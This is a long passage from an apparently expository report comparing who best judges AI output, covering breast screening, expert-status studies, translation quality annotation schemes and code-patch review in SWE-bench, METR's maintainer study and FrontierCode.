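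Breast screening meets both conditions, but readers get more feedback on false alarms than on missed cancers. When a reader calls back a healthy woman, follow-up tests show the mistake. A missed cancer is found only if the other reader catches it or the woman later develops symptoms, and the national database did not link those later cancers to individual readers. This could explain why experienced readers raise fewer false alarms but find no more cancers, though nobody has tested that explanation here. If it is right, a team checking AI output should tell raters about the errors they missed as well as the correct output they wrongly flagged. Seeding the output with known errors is an easy way to do this.

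Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing fields. Psychologists who studied decisions had found experts biased and unreliable, while those who studied thinking had found them far better than novices. Shanteau argued that both were right about the tasks they had studied. Experts tend to be reliable where problems repeat, feedback is available and what they judge does not change, as in chess. They tend to be unreliable where they have to predict human behaviour and disagree about what they are looking at. This can change, since a field can become more predictable as its methods improve. By this standard, a rater checking for a wrong drug dose should be more reliable than one judging whether a chatbot's reply will comfort someone.

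Reputation is a less reliable guide to experts' performance than most experts expect. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as public health, quarantine and ecology. Participants rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions in their field, then answered five to ten of them. They agreed closely about who the best experts were, even in groups where most people knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. Their ratings generally rose with years of experience.

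Those ratings barely predicted accuracy. After group discussion, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, with negative values meaning that higher-status people were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with 13 to 25 people in each workshop, only a strong one would have been. Five of the six were negative, as expected, and the average of all six was about −0.21. Status therefore probably helps predict accuracy a little, though it would explain less than 5% of the variation.

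*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later exercise with 76 specialists on the Great Barrier Reef, found no clear difference in performance by title, age or employer. People who had published at least one technical report or paper were somewhat better at judging how sure they should be.

Doctors with more years of practice can perform worse. In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' experience relates to quality of care. About half found that performance declined with years in practice on every outcome measured, and only two found any straightforward improvement. Many of the outcomes were knowledge of current standards or adherence to them, which favours doctors who trained recently. A long-serving doctor may therefore be a poor judge of whether an AI's advice follows the latest guideline but still be good at noticing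 that a patient looks ill.

### Credentials as a screen

Defenders of credentials can fairly object that much of this evidence comes from studies of people who already hold a licence or degree. These credentials are meant to keep incompetent people out, so researchers will find that further qualifications matter little because the people who would have done badly are not in the sample.

Statisticians call this restriction of range, and its effect can be large. If r is the correlation between status and accuracy among everyone who might be asked, and u is the spread of status inside the selected group as a fraction of the spread outside it, then for a straight-line relationship:

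correlation inside the group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.6, a strong relationship, and status varies only 30% as much within the group as it does across everyone, the correlation within the group falls to 0.22, about the size of the average in Burgman's workshops. These inputs are hypothetical. The workshops did include relative novices, but the organisers had invited everyone for their relevant training and experience, so the results can't show how a random member of the public would have done. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally beat laypeople within their own field.

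If the reply is right, credentials should matter more in a mixed group, and one recent study supports this. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, asked 481 German clinicians whether 30 photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, the softening of skin by prolonged contact with fluid. The dermatologists, dermatology trainees and nurses with a certificate in wound care, who made up about half the group, got 85% right, compared with 73% for the other doctors and nurses. With other factors held constant, the qualification was associated with accuracy about 8 percentage points higher, while years of work and having specialised in wounds at some point made no detectable difference.

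Part of that advantage may come from the reference standard, since the correct answers came from wound experts, including nurses and doctors with the same wound-care certificate, rather than from a biopsy. The researchers limited this problem by using only photographs on which the experts all agreed.

The wound study and the breast screening figures can be reconciled because the wound-care certificate and the mammography course both certify the exact task under test. A nurse or radiographer can earn one without a medical degree. Every radiographer in the screening comparison already had such a qualification, so the comparison shows only that a medical degree added little to it. It does not support letting untrained people read mammograms. For someone hiring raters, a qualification in the specific task is worth requiring, and among people who hold it, scores on items with known answers are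 a better basis for weighting their judgments than rank. The general degree that many AI developers ask for is much less closely related to the work.

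## Machine translation: professional translators, trained bilinguals and crowdworkers

Machine translation has an unusually long record of different kinds of people judging the same AI output. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition between translation systems. Its judges have included crowdworkers, researchers and professional translators, and other teams have often had their own judges re-mark its texts. Translation has no objective test comparable to a biopsy, so nearly every score in this field measures one person's judgment against another's.

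### Claims that machines had matched human translators

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100, and the researchers found no significant difference between the scores for the machine and professional translations.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. They ranked three translations of each sentence, one by a human, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google's. A statistical method called TrueSkill turned the rankings into scores. On articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's. The bilingual researchers put it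 only 0.38 points ahead, which was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13.

Toral and colleagues think people without translation training overlook subtle differences. They cite an earlier study of 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine output higher than professionals did and corrected very little of it. But their own experiment had only five judges, three researchers and two professionals, and native language may explain some of the gap between the two groups. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker.

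Professionals can miss errors too if they see too little of the text. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professional translators which of two translations was more accurate. With isolated sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, again no significant difference. With whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. In one article, the machine called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, an error that a translator who saw only the second sentence would have little reason to suspect.

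Some problems are visible even to people who cannot read the original. Läubli and colleagues also had native English revisers judge how well the translations read, without showing them the Chinese. The revisers preferred the human version even for single sentences, by 51% to 32%. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), creative writers and copy editors who read only the English strongly preferred human translations of fiction to Google's, as did literary translators.

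A later study gives a more mixed picture of professionals. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, re-examined three results from WMT 2019 with 14 judges:

| Direction | Translators' choices | Non-translators' choices |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | Human 42%, machine 34% | Human 46%, machine 36% |
| English to German | Human 37%, machine 35% | Human 37%, machine 42% |
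| German to English | One chose human 46%, machine 34%; the other chose human 57%, machine 35% | The only one chose human 19%, machine 66% |

The rest are ties. For Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human translation, so professional experience made no visible difference. For German into English, the groups disagreed sharply, but the non-translator group had only one person, which is a poor sample. For English into German, neither group had a significant preference.

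Toral also asks whose opinion should count. Most people who use machine translation are not translators, so if they cannot tell it from human translation, perhaps it is good enough for them. That is reasonable for style but less so for accuracy, because a reader who doesn't know the original language cannot tell when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

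An overall score does not show what a judge noticed. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, therefore had professional translators mark individual errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The translator highlights each error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The severity determines how many points it costs:

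| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark, a matter of opinion | 0 |

For example, a sentence with a major mistranslation, an awkward phrase and a misplaced quotation mark scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1, where lower is better. Translators mark at most five errors per segment (a sentence or short passage), so the worst possible score is 25. Freitag's team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished the systems.

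They applied the scheme to ten translations from WMT 2020 in each of two language directions, with six professionals for each direction and three of them marking every segment. They also collected simple ratings from 0 to 6, from crowdworkers and from a separate group of professionals. These are some of the results for English into German:

| Translation | Original WMT rank | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM points |
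|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1st | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| Human A | 4th | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| Human P | 10th | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| Tohoku, the best machine system on MQM | 3rd | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |
| Online-A, the worst machine system on MQM | 8th | 4.85 (10th) | 3.32 (10th) | 2.99 (10th) |

Human P ranked tenth with crowdworkers but third with professionals. Linguists produced it by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could, changing both words and sentence structure. Freitag and colleagues think less experienced judges prefer literal translations because these are easier to check against the original, while professionals can see that a free translation is also correct. If so, crowdworkers wrongly penalize good translations as well as miss errors in bad ones.

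The rise from tenth to third overstates the effect of replacing crowdworkers with professionals, because the original judges for this direction were a mix of researchers and translators. They also used a different scale and rated less than half of the segments. In the two columns of ratings from 0 to 6, which are a fairer comparison, Human P rises only from fifth to third. The two groups differ more in the spread of their scores. Crowdworkers' averages for the ten translations span 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for professionals, so crowdworkers barely separated the best from the worst.

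Chinese-to-English translation showed the same pattern. Crowdworkers using the 0 to 6 scale ranked the two human translations second and seventh out of ten, while professionals ranked them first and second. Most of the automatic metrics the team tested (programs that score translations) also matched the professionals' MQM rankings better than WMT's original human judgments did.

Professionals still varied a good deal. The harshest MQM annotator for Chinese into English gave 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, although the annotators rated similar amounts of output from each system.

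Error marking also does not suit every judge. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, found that professionals rating literary passages on a simple scale preferred the human translation about 94% of the time. Students preferred it about 82% of the time when they picked the best and worst versions, but only about 42% of the time when they marked errors with MQM. A literary translation can be dull without containing anything a student would mark as an error. Direct comparison may therefore work better than a detailed error scheme for judges with little experience.

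### How many errors people mark

MQM is slow and expensive, so Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a simpler scheme, ESA. Annotators highlight errors as major or minor, without categories, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. The team tested it on English into German by having three new groups mark translations that WMT's own MQM annotators had already marked:

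| Annotators | Scheme | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bilinguals | ESA | 0.45 |
| 10 translators | ESA | 1.00 |
| 10 professionals with MQM experience | MQM | 0.53 |
| WMT's own MQM annotators | MQM | 3.37 |

Two groups with MQM experience, using much the same scheme on the same text, differed by a factor of six. They used different software and saw the translations in a different order, but Kocmi and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the annotators themselves. An MQM qualification is evidently a poor predictor of how thorough an annotator will be.

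Some of the errors that the three new groups missed were serious. As a check, the team had replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." The new MQM group marked only 76% of these planted errors, and ESA annotators marked 56%. The ESA annotators still gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, so they often noticed that something was wrong without highlighting it.

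Although the new MQM group found so few errors, it agreed with WMT's annotators on which of two systems was better in 95% of pairs. Ranking the systems by ESA scores gave the same level of agreement. Annotators who miss most errors in every system can still tell which system makes more of them. A team that misses most errors may therefore be good enough for choosing between AI models but unsafe for catching individual errors before they reach a user.

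### More expertise, or more time?

The typical ESA annotator in that experiment spent 34 seconds on a segment, and the typical MQM annotator spent 49. In 2025, Popov, Negodin and colleagues at Yandex and Together AI argued in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that this was too little time to assess good modern translations, whose errors are subtle. They recruited 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation, considerable industry experience and good results on an editing test.

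These professionals used a new scheme, RATE, in which they gave each error a category, a severity from 1 to 5 and a comment, then scored accuracy and fluency separately. A larger group of in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English, marked the same English-to-Russian translations using ESA. The company did not require them to have a degree or translation experience. The team compared both groups with the WMT 2024 annotators, who had also used ESA.

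| | WMT annotators | In-house bilinguals | Professional linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Negligible errors | No such level | No such level | 0.33 |

The largest difference, between the WMT annotators and the in-house bilinguals, probably has little to do with credentials. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which reused the WMT annotations, describes the WMT annotators as professional translators. If that is right, bilinguals who weren't required to have a degree marked five times as many errors as professionals did under the same scheme. The bilinguals also spent about four times as long and had extra examples of typical English-to-Russian errors.

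The time gap is approximate. The 34-second figure appears to come from Kocmi's English-to-German experiment, and a later figure for Russian at WMT 2025 was about 68 seconds.

The professional linguists marked 1.32 more errors per segment than the in-house bilinguals. Almost all of the difference was in minor errors (0.93) and negligible ones (0.33), with major errors accounting for only 0.06. However, RATE counts severities 4 and 5 as major, which may not match the in-house group's definition, so the near tie on major errors is less exact than it looks.

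The study cannot show whether the professionals marked more errors because of their training, since they also spent two and a half times as long on each segment, earned twice the hourly wage and used a scheme that required more detail. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would have had the same people use every scheme, which they could not afford. The time spent also depends partly on how many errors someone finds, since each one takes a while to highlight and describe. To measure how time affects the number of errors found, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by giving some bilinguals one minute per segment and others six.

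Marking more errors also doesn't necessarily mean finding more real ones. Of the bilinguals' marks, 65% overlapped with the professionals' marks, while 52% of the professionals' marks overlapped with the bilinguals'. The other 35% of the bilinguals' marks could be false alarms or errors that the professionals missed, and there is no independent check to determine which.

Yandex had a commercial interest in the ranking, because its own system produced one of the eight translations. Like the WMT annotators, the professionals ranked it fifth on average score, so there is no sign that they favoured it. However, the paper argues that existing schemes give too little weight to fluency, and giving it more could help Yandex's system, which came third for fluency but sixth for accuracy.

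The same professionals rated two machine systems above the human translation for accuracy, but rated the human translation highest for fluency. The accuracy result marks a change from 2018, when expert judges were the ones who rejected claims that machines had matched human translators.

### The same scheme for professionals and bilinguals

A follow-up from a largely Yandex team, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), removed one of these differences by having both groups use RATE with the same training materials. The team collected marks on 600 English-to-Russian translations from professional translators and from "assessors", who were again bilinguals not required to have degrees or translation experience. Three professionals marked each translation. The team used two as the reference standard, scored the third against each and averaged the results. It scored everyone else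 against the same two.

| Who marked the errors | Recall | Precision | Recall of major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% | 55.7% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 49.8% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 26.6% |
| ORBIT-MC, the best machine grader by F1 | 60.3% | 45.8% | 82.0% |

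Professionals also saw two translations side by side, so the fairest comparison is with the assessors in the second row. Professionals found 7.5 percentage points more of the reference errors, with slightly lower precision. Showing assessors two translations together instead of one made an equally large difference, probably because they could see where the translations disagreed and check those places. Side-by-side work also took slightly less time overall.

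Professionals cost about $48,900 per 10,000 segments, compared with $6,500 for assessors. Credentials don't fully explain the professionals' advantage. A degree was preferred but not required, though all of them had to pass an editing test and an interview. They also spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment, while assessors spent 5. Other professionals set the reference standard, which tilts the scores towards professionals.

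Professionals led by almost ten points on major errors. In the first study, the two groups had found nearly equal numbers of major errors, but, as in breast screening, these may not have been the same errors. The evidence suggests that trained bilinguals catch most of what professionals catch, but it doesn't support relying on them to catch every serious error.

The WMT annotators had the highest precision and by far the lowest recall. When they marked an error, a professional usually agreed, but they missed most of the errors the professionals marked.

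### Why experts recover less than half of each other's marks

The professionals' recall of 46.8% may not mean they did poorly, because it was measured against one other professional's list of errors, and two such lists can overlap this little for very different reasons.

Suppose a translation contains 11 real errors, and two experts each independently notice about 47% of them, or roughly five. Each expert's list will then contain about 47% of the other's, although neither has raised a false alarm. A second expert is essential in this case. The same overlap could arise if both experts found every real error and filled the rest of their lists with phrases they personally disliked, but a second expert would then mostly add opinions.

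Both explanations seem partly true. Fluency accounts for 57% of the professionals' marks, and whether a phrase is awkward is often a matter of taste. For major errors, where taste matters less, recall rises to 65.3%. One professional still leaves about a third of another's major errors unmarked, which looks more like oversight.

Individual annotators are also inconsistent over time. When MQM annotators in Kocmi's experiment marked the same translations again after two months, their marks overlapped with their earlier ones only about 30% of the time. Their taste had presumably not changed much, so chance and attention must strongly affect what an annotator marks on a given day.

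The method of matching marks matters less. *Beyond Prompts* counts two marks as the same error if they share at least one character. When a language model matched them by meaning instead, the professionals' F1 rose only from 45.5% to 53.1%.

Annotators outside Yandex also show low overlap. In the Apple study *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared repeated rounds of MQM marks from WMT 2023. The F1 between people was 0.51 for marking overlapping text, 0.45 when both also had to call the error major, and 0.33 when both had to call it minor. Any score against a single expert should therefore be compared with about 50%, which is roughly what another expert would get.

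### Machine graders

By that measure, ORBIT-MC did better than a professional. Three language models mark errors separately, then another model call merges their reports. This costs about $1,720 per 10,000 segments. Its precision was about the same as the professionals', so it did not reach 60.3% recall simply by flagging more text.

The grader's instructions and examples mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 24.6% with an older set of instructions called GEMBA-MQM, and 51.5% with the shorter RATE instructions and two examples that experts had marked together and agreed on. In an earlier test, examples from WMT's annotators lowered F1 slightly, perhaps because the model copied people who miss most errors.

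The comparison favors ORBIT-MC in some ways. ORBIT-MC merges three sets of marks, while each professional worked alone, and a merged report from three professionals would also have higher recall. The team also chose the design using the same 600 translations it reported results on. However, ORBIT-MC also beat a second human annotator on WMT's older MQM data, with an F1 of 39.7% against 35.7% for English into German and 49.9% against 42.9% for Chinese into English. Professionals were still better at identifying which of two translations had the lower weighted error score. They were right 75.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for ORBIT-MC.

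Almaghout and colleagues got weaker results from four other models, which they prompted with written instructions but no examples. On the WMT 2023 data, the best of these matched people on mistranslations, with an F1 of 0.37, but the models scored only 0.02 to 0.06 on punctuation, compared with 0.28 between people. They were also poor at detecting when a translation was in the wrong language or regional variant. A team that uses a machine grader would do well to check it separately on each kind of error, since an average can hide a kind that the grader almost never catches.

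Graders can also assist people. In *Beyond Prompts*, professionals first marked errors in 600 other translations alone, then revised their work after seeing ORBIT-MC's reports. The number of errors they marked rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, but only 0.11 of the increase was in major errors. The average accuracy score they gave fell from 76.6 to 72.3. They did not accept everything in the reports, since these contained 8.09 marks per segment.

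The professionals may have made these revisions because they had overlooked errors, or because the machine swayed them, as happened with the doctors who followed wrong advice. The study measured only how much they changed their minds, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) studied 18 professional translators as they revised error marks made by people and by two automatic systems. According to Almaghout and colleagues, research of this kind has found that revising a machine's marks reveals missed errors and reduces annotation time by up to 12%. Planting known errors in both the translations and the machine's error marks would show how much of the gain is real.

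## Software: project maintainers, outside developers and automated tests

A developer can check code by running it, which isn't possible with a translation. Most projects keep a set of automated tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the correct one. AI researchers use these tests to grade code written by AI models. In SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, a model receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must write a patch, a change to the code meant to fix the problem. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the project's own fix and breaks nothing that worked before.

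In a real project, a patch also needs approval from a maintainer, one of the developers who look after the code and decide which changes to merge into the official version. Maintainers and skilled outside developers are both practitioners, and they differ mainly in how well they know the project.

### What maintainers know about their own project

Some of this knowledge is about conventions, such as how a project names things and where it keeps its tests. A newcomer can often learn these in a few minutes from written guidelines. Past decisions are harder to learn about. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a problem report from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, about a setting called "copy" that the program ignored. The project had chosen to phase the setting out, and the test requires a warning in the exact words contributors settled on while discussing the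 fix. The report given to models mentions neither the decision nor the wording, so an outsider might reasonably make the setting work instead.

Maintainers also have some idea of which parts of the code are likely to change, so they may turn down a patch that works today because it would make a later change harder.

Much of this knowledge is on public record, so not all of it is tacit in Polanyi's sense. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose tests require a setting called edit_only that the task description does not specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the setting around version 4.1. OpenAI treats this as contamination because a model that has seen the answers in training has an unfair advantage, though a human contributor who had read the release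 notes would simply be well informed. The tacit part is more likely a maintainer's sense of which past decisions matter for a given patch.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainer

In March 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of automated tests with maintainers' reviews. It recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that developers had screened for faulty tasks. The tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR used the 31 that failed to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

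The maintainers worked in GitHub to keep the exercise close to a normal code review, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had prompted the models to write proper ones. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason for any rejection.

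They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had in fact merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR takes that as the baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 74% of tasks and maintainers would accept them on 34%, a gap of 40 percentage points. The adjustment raises 34% to 50%, which cuts the gap to 24 points. The real results were similar. Across the five models, the adjustment cut the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

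The 68% shows that maintainers' verdicts are not a perfect standard either. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so many rejections were probably about finishing touches. The projects' standards may also have changed since the original merges.

The adjustment is rough. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also accounts for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad ones they accept. If they wrongly accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw score of 34% would mean that about 41% of the model's patches were good, rather than 50%.

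Still, the gap appeared in all three projects, at about 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx. Even when METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, scores were only about half as high as the tests suggested.

METR sorted the maintainers' objections into three main groups, from least to most serious:

- **Code quality:** the code is long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's standards.
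- **Breaking other code:** the patch fixes the problem but damages something else.
- **Core functionality:** the patch has bugs or does not solve the problem.

A few rejections had no recorded reason.

These objections draw on different kinds of knowledge. When a patch passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem, a careful outside developer might well catch the bug. Maintainers know the project's standards better, although anyone can see that code is long-winded. The mix of objections also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed on core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many failures were no longer test failures but problems with code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

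In METR's study, the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the problems, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. The study covered one benchmark and one way of running the models, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing over time, but this depended on which models it included.

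The study's main limitation for choosing reviewers is that it did not measure agreement between maintainers. The two scikit-learn maintainers split their project's patches at random instead of both reviewing the same ones.

### Two patches that do the same thing

A patch can have a weakness that no test of its current behavior would reveal. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that the AI coding company Cognition built with open-source maintainers. The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model must write one function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It must then use this function wherever the code prints a warning.

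The code that the benchmark accepts sends every line of a multi-line warning through LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through LOG_WARNING and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way.

If the project later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the accepted version would send the whole message there, while Claude's version would send only the first line and leave the rest on the screen. This may never happen, and Lu and colleagues say only that the function could change. A maintainer should be better able than a stranger to judge how likely the change is and whether it justifies refusing a patch that works.

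However, the explanation of this example comes from Andrew He, an engineer at Cognition and a champion competitive programmer, not the project's maintainer. A skilled outsider can evidently understand the problem once someone has written a criterion about it, but the example doesn't show whether he would have raised it unprompted.

### From a merge decision to a score

FrontierCode's first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They had to break the question "would I merge this?" into separate criteria that a computer could check, which likely left out some of their judgment.

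| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model can first adapt them to details such as the function names in the patch |
| Does it break anything, or fail the project's build and style checks? | Runs commands in the project |
| Do the model's own tests detect the problem? | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
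| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits the files and number of lines it may change, sometimes with a language model checking where the changes fall |
| Is it readable, and does it follow the project's conventions? | A language model compares it with a written criterion |

The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. Failing a blocking criterion would stop a merge. These criteria include correctness but can also cover performance or changes to unrelated files. Failing a non-blocking criterion, such as style or readability, would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, so a patch that misses only a style point worth 10% scores 90%. Claude's version prints the right text but scores zero because it doesn't send all the lines of a warning through LOG_WARNING,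 which is a blocking criterion.

Each task author also tried to break their own criteria. They played a lazy or dishonest programmer trying to get a bad patch accepted, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference one to check that the criteria were not too rigid. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looked for further loopholes. The author then wrote four solutions meant to earn scores ranging from 0 to 100%, and other reviewers checked the result. Like seeding errors, this process covers only the faults that someone thinks of.

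Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, which has 43% more blocking criteria and requires larger changes. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a developer could infer from the instructions and the code. For example, a model told about a bug in one part of the code should also fix the same bug in a related part.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
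|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The four models in the table scored within about 10 points of each other on version 1.1 but were spread over 28 points on version 2.0. The larger tasks may explain some of the wider gap, so it doesn't measure only how well the models infer what a maintainer wants. A single score also combines ordinary bugs with poor design.

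Building version 2.0 also turned up faults in code that projects had already merged. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's own change, up from 60% in the first version. Not all of these differences are necessarily corrections, but Cognition reports that human and automated review often found subtle cases that the merged code did not handle. In one task, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the project's own version. A person confirmed it, and Cognition then reported it to the maintainers. A slower check can find faults that maintainers miss in ordinary review, even though they may know their project best.

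### Outside developers checking the tests

Developers from outside the projects screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before METR's maintainers worked on it. In 2024, OpenAI worked with 93 experienced Python developers to check 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. The developers had to pass an entry test and had time to get to know each project, but did not need previous experience with it.

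Three developers separately gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the description left out something essential and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three developers' ratings, so a single 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, including those with other major problems. About 540 were left, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

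Many of those 500 were still faulty. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on particular details of how the code was written. One test file imports a function by the name get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails.
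- In 18.8%, the tests covered something that the description left out. One description reports a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs that the project had fixed together.
- Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose from those a model had struggled with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks the engineers did not audit. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, an AI research group, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

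The 2024 developers may still have caught most of the faults. They removed about 1,160 tasks, and OpenAI accepts that some of these were probably fine. If three-quarters were faulty, the developers found 870 faulty tasks and missed at least 82, a recall of up to 91%. Three independent reviewers would achieve that if each found about 56% of the faults. These numbers are rough, but 56% is not far from how often one professional translator marks an error that another has marked.

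OpenAI describes the people who found the remaining faults only as experienced software engineers, so their findings also don't show that the screening needed maintainers. Each task had twice as many reviewers as in the screening, a second team checked the findings, and a capable model had already failed the tasks under review. Any of these differences could explain why they found more.

Maintainers might even be worse than outsiders at noticing what a task description leaves out. Someone who remembers why a project added get_annotation may not notice that the description never mentions it, whereas an outsider has only the description to go on. None of these studies tested this, but it would help explain an apparent conflict between the METR and OpenAI results. METR showed maintainers the 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found only one task where the tests had rejected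 a valid patch. OpenAI's engineers thought tests rejecting valid solutions were common.

The samples differ, and 27 tasks is not many, but the two groups were also answering different questions. For the "copy" setting in scikit-learn, an outsider would probably call the test unfair, because making the setting work is a sensible response to the problem report. A maintainer who wants to phase the setting out would reject a patch that makes it work, for much the same reason that the patch fails the test. A team should therefore ask outsiders whether a task is fair to someone who has only the description, and maintainers whether the resulting patch belongs in the project.

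### Engineers and AI agents checking the same tasks

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which had not gone through the 2024 screening, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents explored each project's code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

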